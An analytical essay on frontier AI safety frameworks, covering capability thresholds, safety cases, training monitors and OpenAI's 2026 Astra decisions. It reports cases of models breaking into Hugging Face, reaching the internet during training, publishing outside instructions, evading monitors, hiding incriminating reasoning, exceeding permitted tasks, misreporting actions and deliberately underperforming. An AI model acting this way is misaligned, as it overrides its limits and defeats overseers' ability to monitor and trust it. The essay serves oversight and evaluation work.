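The 59-task threshold is correct only under the developer's assumptions about the number of attackers, the quality of defences and the cost of an attack. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Situation | Chance of reaching the important machines at which the limit is met | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As first estimated | 0.44 | 59 tasks |
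| Criminals with the model make 400 attacks a year instead of 300 | 0.33 | 37 tasks |
| Better defences stop a quarter of break-ins, with or without the model | 0.56 | 81 tasks |
| Each successful attack costs $10 million instead of $5 million, with or without the model | 0.28 | 26 tasks |

The new model solves 50 tasks in every row but exceeds the limit in two of them. A company that tested it once and didn't revisit the result would miss this. The margin is also small, because at the new model's level of ability, 333 attacks a year are enough to bring the added damage to $30 million.

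The developer could deal with this by recording its assumptions beside the threshold and recalculating when one of them no longer holds, for example when security companies report more than 330 attacks. It should probably also recalculate on fixed dates, because otherwise its staff may raise the threshold promptly when defences improve but delay lowering it when criminals become more active.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

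The large developers describe their published thresholds in words, without a calculation like this one. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks an ability if the company can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of ability meet these criteria, and each has two levels.

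| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
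| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI requires strong security during the development of a model at the High level. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. A model that can break into computers might get around the company's own monitoring, so if a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before staff use the model on a large scale.

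At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Under the framework, the company must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer connection between tests and safeguards, but objects that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work. The post also expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, above all the one for cybersecurity, the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Setting that threshold too high would delay two kinds of protection.

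OpenAI has a second set of levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. But the Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while the newer document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from limits on harm, the document about smaller harms would probably have lower ones. The shared wording suggests that OpenAI described the worrying abilities first and used the harm figures only to decide which dangers to cover.

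### The promised rewrite

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It appears not to have done so. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way by then.

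On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold as defined in 2025. At the end of that month, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training. In November, OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. But the company does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026.

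The delay matters most at the Critical level, where the 2025 text put off specifying the required safeguards. OpenAI has since described the protections it gave Astra and judged them sufficient. But it hadn't published a standard beforehand that outsiders could compare them with, and allowing that comparison is the main thing a threshold is supposed to do.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic built its original 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* on "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. The current policy still lists capability thresholds, now paired with the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

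The CB-1 threshold covers models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it calls for Anthropic to keep or improve its existing protections. CB-2 covers models that can replace a leading specialist in work on new, far deadlier weapons, and it calls for Anthropic to extend those protections to more uses. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry at CB-2 is closer to a risk threshold because it concerns how much more likely a catastrophe becomes, although it sets no numerical limit.

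The remaining thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Automated research has been hard to define. In April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and new weapons. Such revisions are reasonable when a definition turns out to be ambiguous, but they make it harder to tell whether a later model is safer or the company has changed the threshold.

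Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. In the September 2025 version they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. DeepMind also has a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts the additions on manipulation and misalignment in the company's favour. Several of the definitions refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale, which in principle includes likelihood, but DeepMind doesn't give a figure for that likelihood.

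DeepMind also runs early-warning tests, and sets each test's alert threshold so that a model should reach it before the critical level. An alert leads to a response plan, which can include stronger protection against theft of the weights and a safety case that the company reviews before release. The imaginary developer could do the same. If its models typically gain 12 tasks between one round of testing and the next, it should set the alert 12 below the threshold, at 47 tasks, which the new model would trigger with its 50.

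### Showing that a model is below a threshold

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to show that the model lacks an ability. The simplest evidence is failure at an easier task than the dangerous one. A model that can't move between two machines in a simple practice network almost certainly can't do so in a well-defended company. Success at the easy task proves much less, because real networks have defenders and unfamiliar software. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

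A model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability only if the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. OpenAI's testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, at its most capable settings, with the best available scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps). If the company planned to publish the weights, it might also train the model further on the dangerous task, as a criminal could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to make it perform better.

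The number of attempts matters too. If a model completes a certain attack 1% of the time and testers try it 20 times, there is an 82% chance that every attempt will fail. A criminal who can automate 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row, which is practical for a short automated task but not for one that needs a week of supervision per attempt.

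OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds" chosen in advance. If a model stays below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can conclude that no further action is necessary. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The final judgement is based on all of this evidence, including how good the tests were, so a model can cross an indicative threshold without OpenAI declaring that it has reached High or Critical.

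A model that underperforms on purpose would undermine the whole procedure. For such cases, OpenAI plans either to use testing methods that overcome the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. In its August report, Anthropic makes an argument with several parts, including the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists limitations, including that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This approach is more candid than a bare pass mark, but its conclusion rests on judgement as well as measurement.

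### Acting when a threshold "cannot be ruled out"

The evidence near a threshold is often too weak to show whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI states in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In Astra's case, OpenAI tightened its security and paused some internal work 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical.

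This practice puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible when wrongly clearing a model is much worse than wrongly restricting it. If a developer thinks it is 19 times as bad, then by the formula for weighing the two mistakes, the developer should act once there is a 5% chance that the model is over the threshold. It doesn't have to wait for months of testing that might settle the question.

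A company can't completely rule out that a model is over a capability threshold, so whether it clears the model depends on how much doubt it will accept. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks puts a number on that. One reviewer might clear a model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold while another refuses at 2%, and both could claim to be following the policy. A stated maximum probability would at least give reviewers the same standard, though their estimates would still be rough.

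### Tests at their ceiling

A test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

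That result would be enough for a threshold of eight hours, which the model clearly exceeds. It wouldn't show whether the model had reached a threshold of 40 hours, about a working week. The model might manage 17-hour tasks or 60-hour ones, and the developer could only report that it can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. It would have to report the same about every later model until somebody made a harder test. Such tests are expensive, because timing three experts on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would mean paying for 6,000 hours of skilled work.

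OpenAI had this problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company also worried that Astra might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training (contamination). It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke through both.

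The expert work was much better evidence than the perfect score because it was close to the wording of the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. But such work is slow and hard to repeat, so it lacks much of the convenience that made ability tests attractive. The result was clear because Astra succeeded. If the experts had found nothing, it would have been hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the experts needed another month.

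The new industry-wide limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would partly avoid the ceiling. One of the proposed measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Models don't run out of text to predict as they run out of puzzles to solve. But according to InfoCom, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. Perplexity is an even less direct measure of harm than a hacking test, and nobody has a risk model linking text prediction to a ransomware attack.

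Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first of these limits to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This change is promising because the limit would depend on the quality of a safeguard as well as on the model's ability. The limit would still need a way to show that monitoring works on models that are good at avoiding it.

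### Ability is not likelihood

The most obvious objection to capability thresholds is that the same ability can carry very different risks. Suppose two companies have models that each solve 50 of the imaginary developer's tasks. One company sells 200 hospitals and banks access to its model, and the other publishes its model's weights, so criminals can freely use only the second model.

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to decide which models get a closer review. Under OpenAI's framework, reaching High leads to a report on the safeguards for that particular release and on the risk that remains. If the threshold is low enough, a mistake means the company writes an unnecessary report, but if it is too high, a dangerous model never reaches the stage where anyone considers who will use it.

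The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds on practical grounds, reporting that companies settled on them because risk was so hard to estimate. That difficulty is a good reason not to let a risk estimate decide every release, but a weaker reason for a company not to disclose the level of risk it had in mind when it chose its thresholds. OpenAI already estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to its governance framework. It could publish the range of risk it associates with each High level, with warnings about uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute similarly wants OpenAI's thresholds to be measurable and linked to tiers of risk.

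### Unequal risks behind equal labels

Two thresholds with the same name may also permit very different amounts of harm. The imaginary developer's cyber threshold corresponds to $30 million of added damage a year. Suppose the developer set its biological threshold at the level of ability in Luca Righetti's epidemic model. Righetti estimates that this ability would add about $100 billion of expected harm a year, more than 3,000 times as much. The developer might call both thresholds "High" and believe it was being equally careful in each field.

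OpenAI defines High capability as an ability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. This definition doesn't limit how much the risk from a "significant" increase in cyberattacks can differ from the risk from a "significant" increase in epidemics. Koessler and colleagues regard consistency between fields as one of the main arguments for having risk thresholds, because it lets a company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm.

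Even a very rough biological estimate is enough to reveal the mismatch. Righetti's figure could easily be ten times too high, but even then the biological threshold would permit over 300 times as much harm as the cyber one. Finding such mismatches is probably the best use of a risk limit for a company that doesn't trust its estimates enough to use them for individual releases.

### Harms that ability tests miss

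Some harms have little to do with what a model *can* do. OpenAI gave an example of this when it compared Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulation and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra is the better hacker of the two, so a ranking by ability would have put them in the wrong order for this danger. (OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and a model that recognised the trap might also have behaved well.)

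Capability thresholds still help here, because a model that can't break into a security system won't do so, whatever it is inclined to try. A low score can therefore rule out this danger too. Once models have the ability, though, the developer needs evidence about their behaviour. OpenAI now asks for such evidence throughout training, and Anthropic's August report treats misaligned behaviour as a separate subject.

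Manipulation is harder to fit into this scheme. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that the risk didn't meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses the company. He points out that the framework's first version had a Critical level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. A model with that ability could presumably do severe harm even with no capabilities in virology or software.

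OpenAI has since added harmful manipulation to its governance framework, but it calls its approach exploratory and doesn't define tiers for it as it does for the other risks. It expects to learn more from monitoring a model after release than from testing it beforehand. That is plausible for political campaigns, which involve many accounts and leave traces. But the company would then discover the problem only after people had started using the model.

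The Frontier Model Forum's account of safety frameworks suggests that companies designed them for severe harms and never meant them to cover every harm. This is fair as long as something else covers the less severe ones. A model that gives slightly bad medical advice to 100 million people might never reach a capability threshold, since giving bad advice takes no special ability. The developer would have to find that harm by counting mistakes in ordinary use and multiplying by the number of users.

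## Decisions during training, internal use and release

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the models' cyber skills. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so even a strict review before release would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had in place for paying customers that July, which were stronger than those in its own laboratory, and concluded that they would have stopped the attack.

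It then tightened its rules for earlier stages, and on 18 November it published an account of them. OpenAI requires a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It relies on different protections at each stage, as described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report:

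| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | The model's own good behaviour, filters and later investigations |

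At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough, given what the model can do and what it has access to. This is a question about residual risk, but OpenAI does not appear to have stated how much is acceptable.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to the November account, staff "may" take a stage decision to the advisory group, so the group might not see every one.

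The other large developers also decide internally. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, one or more internal councils approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold.

The companies differ more in what prompts a review. OpenAI reviews a model when it is about to enter a new stage, DeepMind when it reaches a certain level of ability, and Anthropic every three to six months, when it writes a Risk Report. A periodic report can show that a model has become more dangerous since its last review, for example because staff gave it new tools. But a model could be in use for months before the next report is due. A developer could sensibly combine all three triggers.

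### Planning a training run

Before a training run starts, the developer decides how large it will be and what conditions it must meet. There is no model to test yet, so the developer has to rely on forecasts.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed an industry-wide limit on models' predictive skill, partly for use at this stage. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives some of the company's scores on its measure, log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models that scored below 0.80 were much better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently.

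A developer can usually forecast this kind of score from the size of the planned run, so it could apply the limit before spending money on training. But the scale is narrow, so a model that scored 0.76 instead of the forecast 0.80 would be far more capable than the developer had planned.

Anthropic's decision to delay its pretraining by six weeks also came at this stage. No incident prompted the delay, so it seems to have been a judgement about how fast to proceed.

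### Watching a run

During training, the developer has to keep deciding whether to continue. OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls at this stage. The models haven't finished their safety training. Researchers may use them on a much larger scale than customers do, and once had 10,000 AI agents work together on one mathematical problem. Training also involves a huge number of actions that nobody checks individually. OpenAI therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access, and regularly has its strongest models look for ways out of the training environment.

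Monitoring provides much of the evidence during a run, and false alarms limit how quickly a developer can act on it. Suppose the imaginary developer's model makes a million attempts at training tasks a day, and in one of them it tries to break out. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless attempts would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, the developer needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The developer can't stop the run for every alarm, because the run would never finish.

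OpenAI reduces this work by having automated investigators examine suspicious activity before people do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers. An internet connection during a frontier training run is easier to interpret than some other alarms, because the run should have no connection and any connection means something has failed. OpenAI stops the run automatically if it detects one.

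In August, OpenAI said its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, which on these figures was much longer than its own target allowed.

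OpenAI has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is useful, but it shortens only the last step. In September, most of the delay came between someone starting to investigate and someone stopping the run.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI slowed or stopped its frontier training several times in 2026. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to check their behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI announced this on 18 August and attributed it to the incident and the evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

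Staff reviewed each research workload before letting it resume, and gave priority to moving safety work into the more secure environments. The largest run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October solely because a model had gained internet access. It investigated the failure and added two independent barriers before resuming.

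How much a pause helps depends on the conditions for ending it. In both cases OpenAI resumed after making specific improvements, which is better than only waiting. But OpenAI added the new barriers in response to a failure it already knew about. The September failure happened less than a month after the largest run restarted under the stricter August rules, so meeting those rules was not strong evidence that training was safe.

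The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic, too, found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations.

### Safety cases for training

Under OpenAI's September proposal, the documentation for a frontier reinforcement learning run would ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI would use them earlier, while a model is still in training.

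A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of these with evidence. Suppose the imaginary developer wants to show that a training run is very unlikely to cause serious harm outside the company. It argues that the model probably won't try to break out, that it would probably fail if it tried, and that staff would probably stop it in time if it succeeded. If the chances of failure at these steps are 10%, 2% and 10%, the risk is:

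0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

For the first claim, the evidence might include tests of the model's behaviour; for the second, attempts by other models to break out; and for the third, emergency drills.

OpenAI's guidelines are mostly about how to obtain such evidence. The Indian Express reports that they recommend checking training data both by hand and with AI agents, keeping records that nobody can alter, and using versions of the model from the current run to attack the company's own isolation systems. They also recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting a level at which this blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so internal use and release would need separate safety cases.

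The outside assessments that OpenAI arranged in November have a similar structure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will examine four claims: training didn't reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, strong tests don't bring out subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Readers who doubt the overall conclusion can look for the weakest of these claims.

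### Why a safety case can mislead

The imaginary safety case assumes that the three steps fail independently. But a model clever enough to break out may also be good at hiding what it is doing. If monitoring fails in half of such cases instead of a tenth, the risk rises from 0.02% to 0.1%.

A bigger problem is that the whole argument may be wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer has overlooked some important danger, and that the risk would then be 2%. The overall risk is:

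(0.95 × 0.02%) + (0.05 × 2%) ≈ 0.12%

This is six times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the danger that the developer overlooked, so more evidence for the three original claims would hardly help. The problem is smaller for reactors, which have few sources of danger, but frontier developers keep finding new kinds of behaviour in their models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that the complexity that emerges with each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

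The people who write a safety case usually want the training run to continue. They may look for evidence that supports their claims and stop when they have enough. A developer could pay a second team to argue that the run is unsafe, and give both arguments to whoever decides whether to continue.

Developers that use safety cases also need a risk limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so the developer has to decide what risk is unacceptable before it can tell whether the case succeeds. Without a limit, two reviewers could both read the case correctly and still disagree about whether a risk of 0.12% is acceptable.

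I think none of this makes safety cases useless.

A developer can limit its safety case to conditions it understands, such as a run with no internet access, a fixed number of agents and a maximum level of model ability. If the model exceeds that level during the run, the safety case no longer applies, and the run stops until someone writes a new one. A limited safety case is easier to defend than a general claim that the model is safe, and staff know in advance what would make them stop the run.

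### Internal deployment as a separate decision

Employees often start using a model for ordinary work before the public can. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk. Deliberate misuse is less likely than after public release, because employees are few and the company knows who they are, but the model gains access to the internet, Slack messages, source code and the systems on which the company builds later models.

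The developer gets most of the benefits of internal use, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. A company in a hurry therefore has good reason to approve internal use quickly, and no customer or competitor can object.

Before a model leaves its isolated environment, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others recreate tasks that employees have given to Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see what the model tends to do. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses in its public products. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra had to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before it could be used internally.

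In a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, monitors flagged more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the remaining rate is low enough.

Even if a model completed 54,000 tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, at 95% confidence. If the imaginary developer's employees gave the model 100,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean five or six serious failures a day. Testing a model before internal use therefore can't replace monitoring it while employees use it.

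In July, OpenAI described its internal use of a model for long-running tasks. Among other things, the model had published work outside the company against instructions. While access was on hold, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. When it then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

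OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is a sensible way to handle a bad result, because each step gave staff more evidence before the model got more access. But the test repeated situations the company already knew about, and the model didn't necessarily try the same thing again. The test was therefore better at showing that the company had fixed old problems than at finding new ones.

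### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best-documented example of a capability threshold affecting a company's decisions. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which roughly means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It introduced stricter security and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard.

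OpenAI announced its new controls at once and allowed work that met them to continue. That arguably satisfied its rule against developing a Critical model before specifying the safeguards, but the company was writing the standard while applying it.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began the release. The declaration changed fairly little and mattered less than the company's decision on 7 August to act without waiting for certainty, because OpenAI had already spent almost four weeks preparing for that result.

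OpenAI used the threshold to decide that Astra needed stronger safeguards, but not to decide whether those safeguards were good enough. It judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and cited test results in support. For example, in a set of tests designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but a reader can't turn it into a probability of harm without knowing how many criminals will try, how well the other safeguards work, and how much damage a successful request makes possible. The imaginary developer at least has a rough estimate of each. OpenAI must have had some view of these factors, however vague, to judge that the remaining risk was acceptable, though it might fairly object that such estimates would be too weak to publish.

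OpenAI also restricted the release, at first giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to extend access to people doing defensive work. It gave accounts that seemed risky a version that refused more requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

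Some of the evidence was unfavourable. OpenAI found that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to. Monitoring had therefore become less reliable even though the company was relying on it more. OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because it respected restrictions better in other tests. OpenAI had to judge how to weigh these two kinds of evidence, because no threshold in the framework covers that decision.

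By the end of September, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which tamper with software that other people install) in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But Astra had behaved far better in OpenAI's own test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task.

 

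The two results may be consistent. How often a model carries out an attack depends on its skill as well as its willingness, so a model that tries less often can still succeed more often. The situations also differed, and a model may respect one kind of boundary but not another. A developer that relied on either test alone would have misjudged the risk.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behaviour in internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do and didn't always describe its actions accurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

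Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had improved, though, in being less likely to give up on hard tasks. The two results may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something it shouldn't. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* makes a similar point about models with more freedom to act.

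This decision was costly and shows that OpenAI's review can stop a release. But the company doesn't appear to have published the standard a model must meet. It might be a maximum rate of unauthorised actions, a rule that a new model must behave at least as well as the last one, or just the reviewers' judgement. If each model is compared with the last one, a poorly behaved model could make it easier for the next to pass.

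In November, OpenAI said only that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This doesn't rule out releasing an improved version, although some news reports described the release as cancelled.

### What triggered each decision

The table covers OpenAI's main decisions of this kind in 2026.

| When | Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Paused internal use of a model for long-running tasks | Incidents during use |
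| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | A capability threshold that Astra might have reached |
| Announced 18 August | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back the largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident, together with the possible Critical level |
| 1–3 September | Released Astra with restricted cyber abilities | A capability threshold for the extra safeguards, and judgement for the release |
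| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and evaluating the most capable models | An incident during training |
| 28 September | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement, based on behaviour in tests |

OpenAI does not appear to have published a probability of harm for any of these decisions. It published test scores, descriptions of failures and how long its staff took to respond, but nothing an outsider could compare with a limit such as the imaginary developer's 0.5%.

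Incidents played a part in half of the decisions. The company deserves some credit for responding, since it could have carried on training. But incidents are a poor substitute for limits, because a company that waits for one acts too late to prevent the first harm. The Hugging Face break-in could have been much worse. Safety policies were supposed to make companies act earlier. The first version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, describes conditions in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for halting development if safeguards are inadequate, as well as tests before, during and after deployment.

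Companies could make better use of incidents by deciding in advance how to respond to each type. The imaginary developer might decide that if a training run makes an unexplained connection to the internet, it will stop all similar runs and restart them only after someone outside the project has approved the explanation. The run would then not continue while staff argued about whether the incident was serious enough to stop it. Staff would also find it harder to dismiss a small failure because nothing bad had come of it, as shuttle managers did with the damaged seals.

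### Revising the estimate after release

A developer should revise its risk estimate after release, when it has much more evidence about its model. Suppose the imaginary developer approves its model and then counts successful ransomware attacks. It had expected two attacks a year without the model and 7.2 with it, which would add $26 million of damage a year. To allow for uncertainty, it gives 7.2 attacks a 50% chance of being right. It gives a 25% chance each to four attacks a year ($10 million of added damage) and 16 a year ($70 million). The mean added damage is $33 million a year.

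After six months, it works out how well each theory predicted the number of attacks and adjusts the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

| Successful attacks in six months | Chance that the true rate is 16 a year | Mean added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 25% | $33 million |
| 2 | 2% | $20 million |
| 4 | 11% | $28 million |
| 7 | 61% | $53 million |

With four attacks, slightly more than the 3.6 that the developer's main theory predicted, the mean still falls because the worst theory, which accounted for most of the expected damage, becomes less likely. With seven attacks, the mean rises well above the $30 million limit, so the board should look at the model again.

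Real data would be harder to interpret. Companies often hide ransomware attacks, so the developer might count seven when there had been 14. A rise in attacks could also come from a rival's model or a new criminal gang. If the developer can identify the criminals behind a particular attack, it could check its own records to see whether they used its model.

This approach hardly works for the rarest and worst harms. Suppose the developer thinks the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is equally likely to be 0.4% or 2%. After a year without one, the probability that 2% is correct falls only from 50% to 49.6%. The developer has to check the parts of the estimate instead. If it finds that criminals can regularly get round its account checks, so that the safeguards remove half of the risk instead of four fifths, it should raise its estimate from 0.4% to 1% without waiting for an attack.

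OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or attempts to copy the model. They can combine information from several accounts, which helps when each account's requests look harmless by themselves. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident involving misaligned behaviour. If people disagree about the proposal, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

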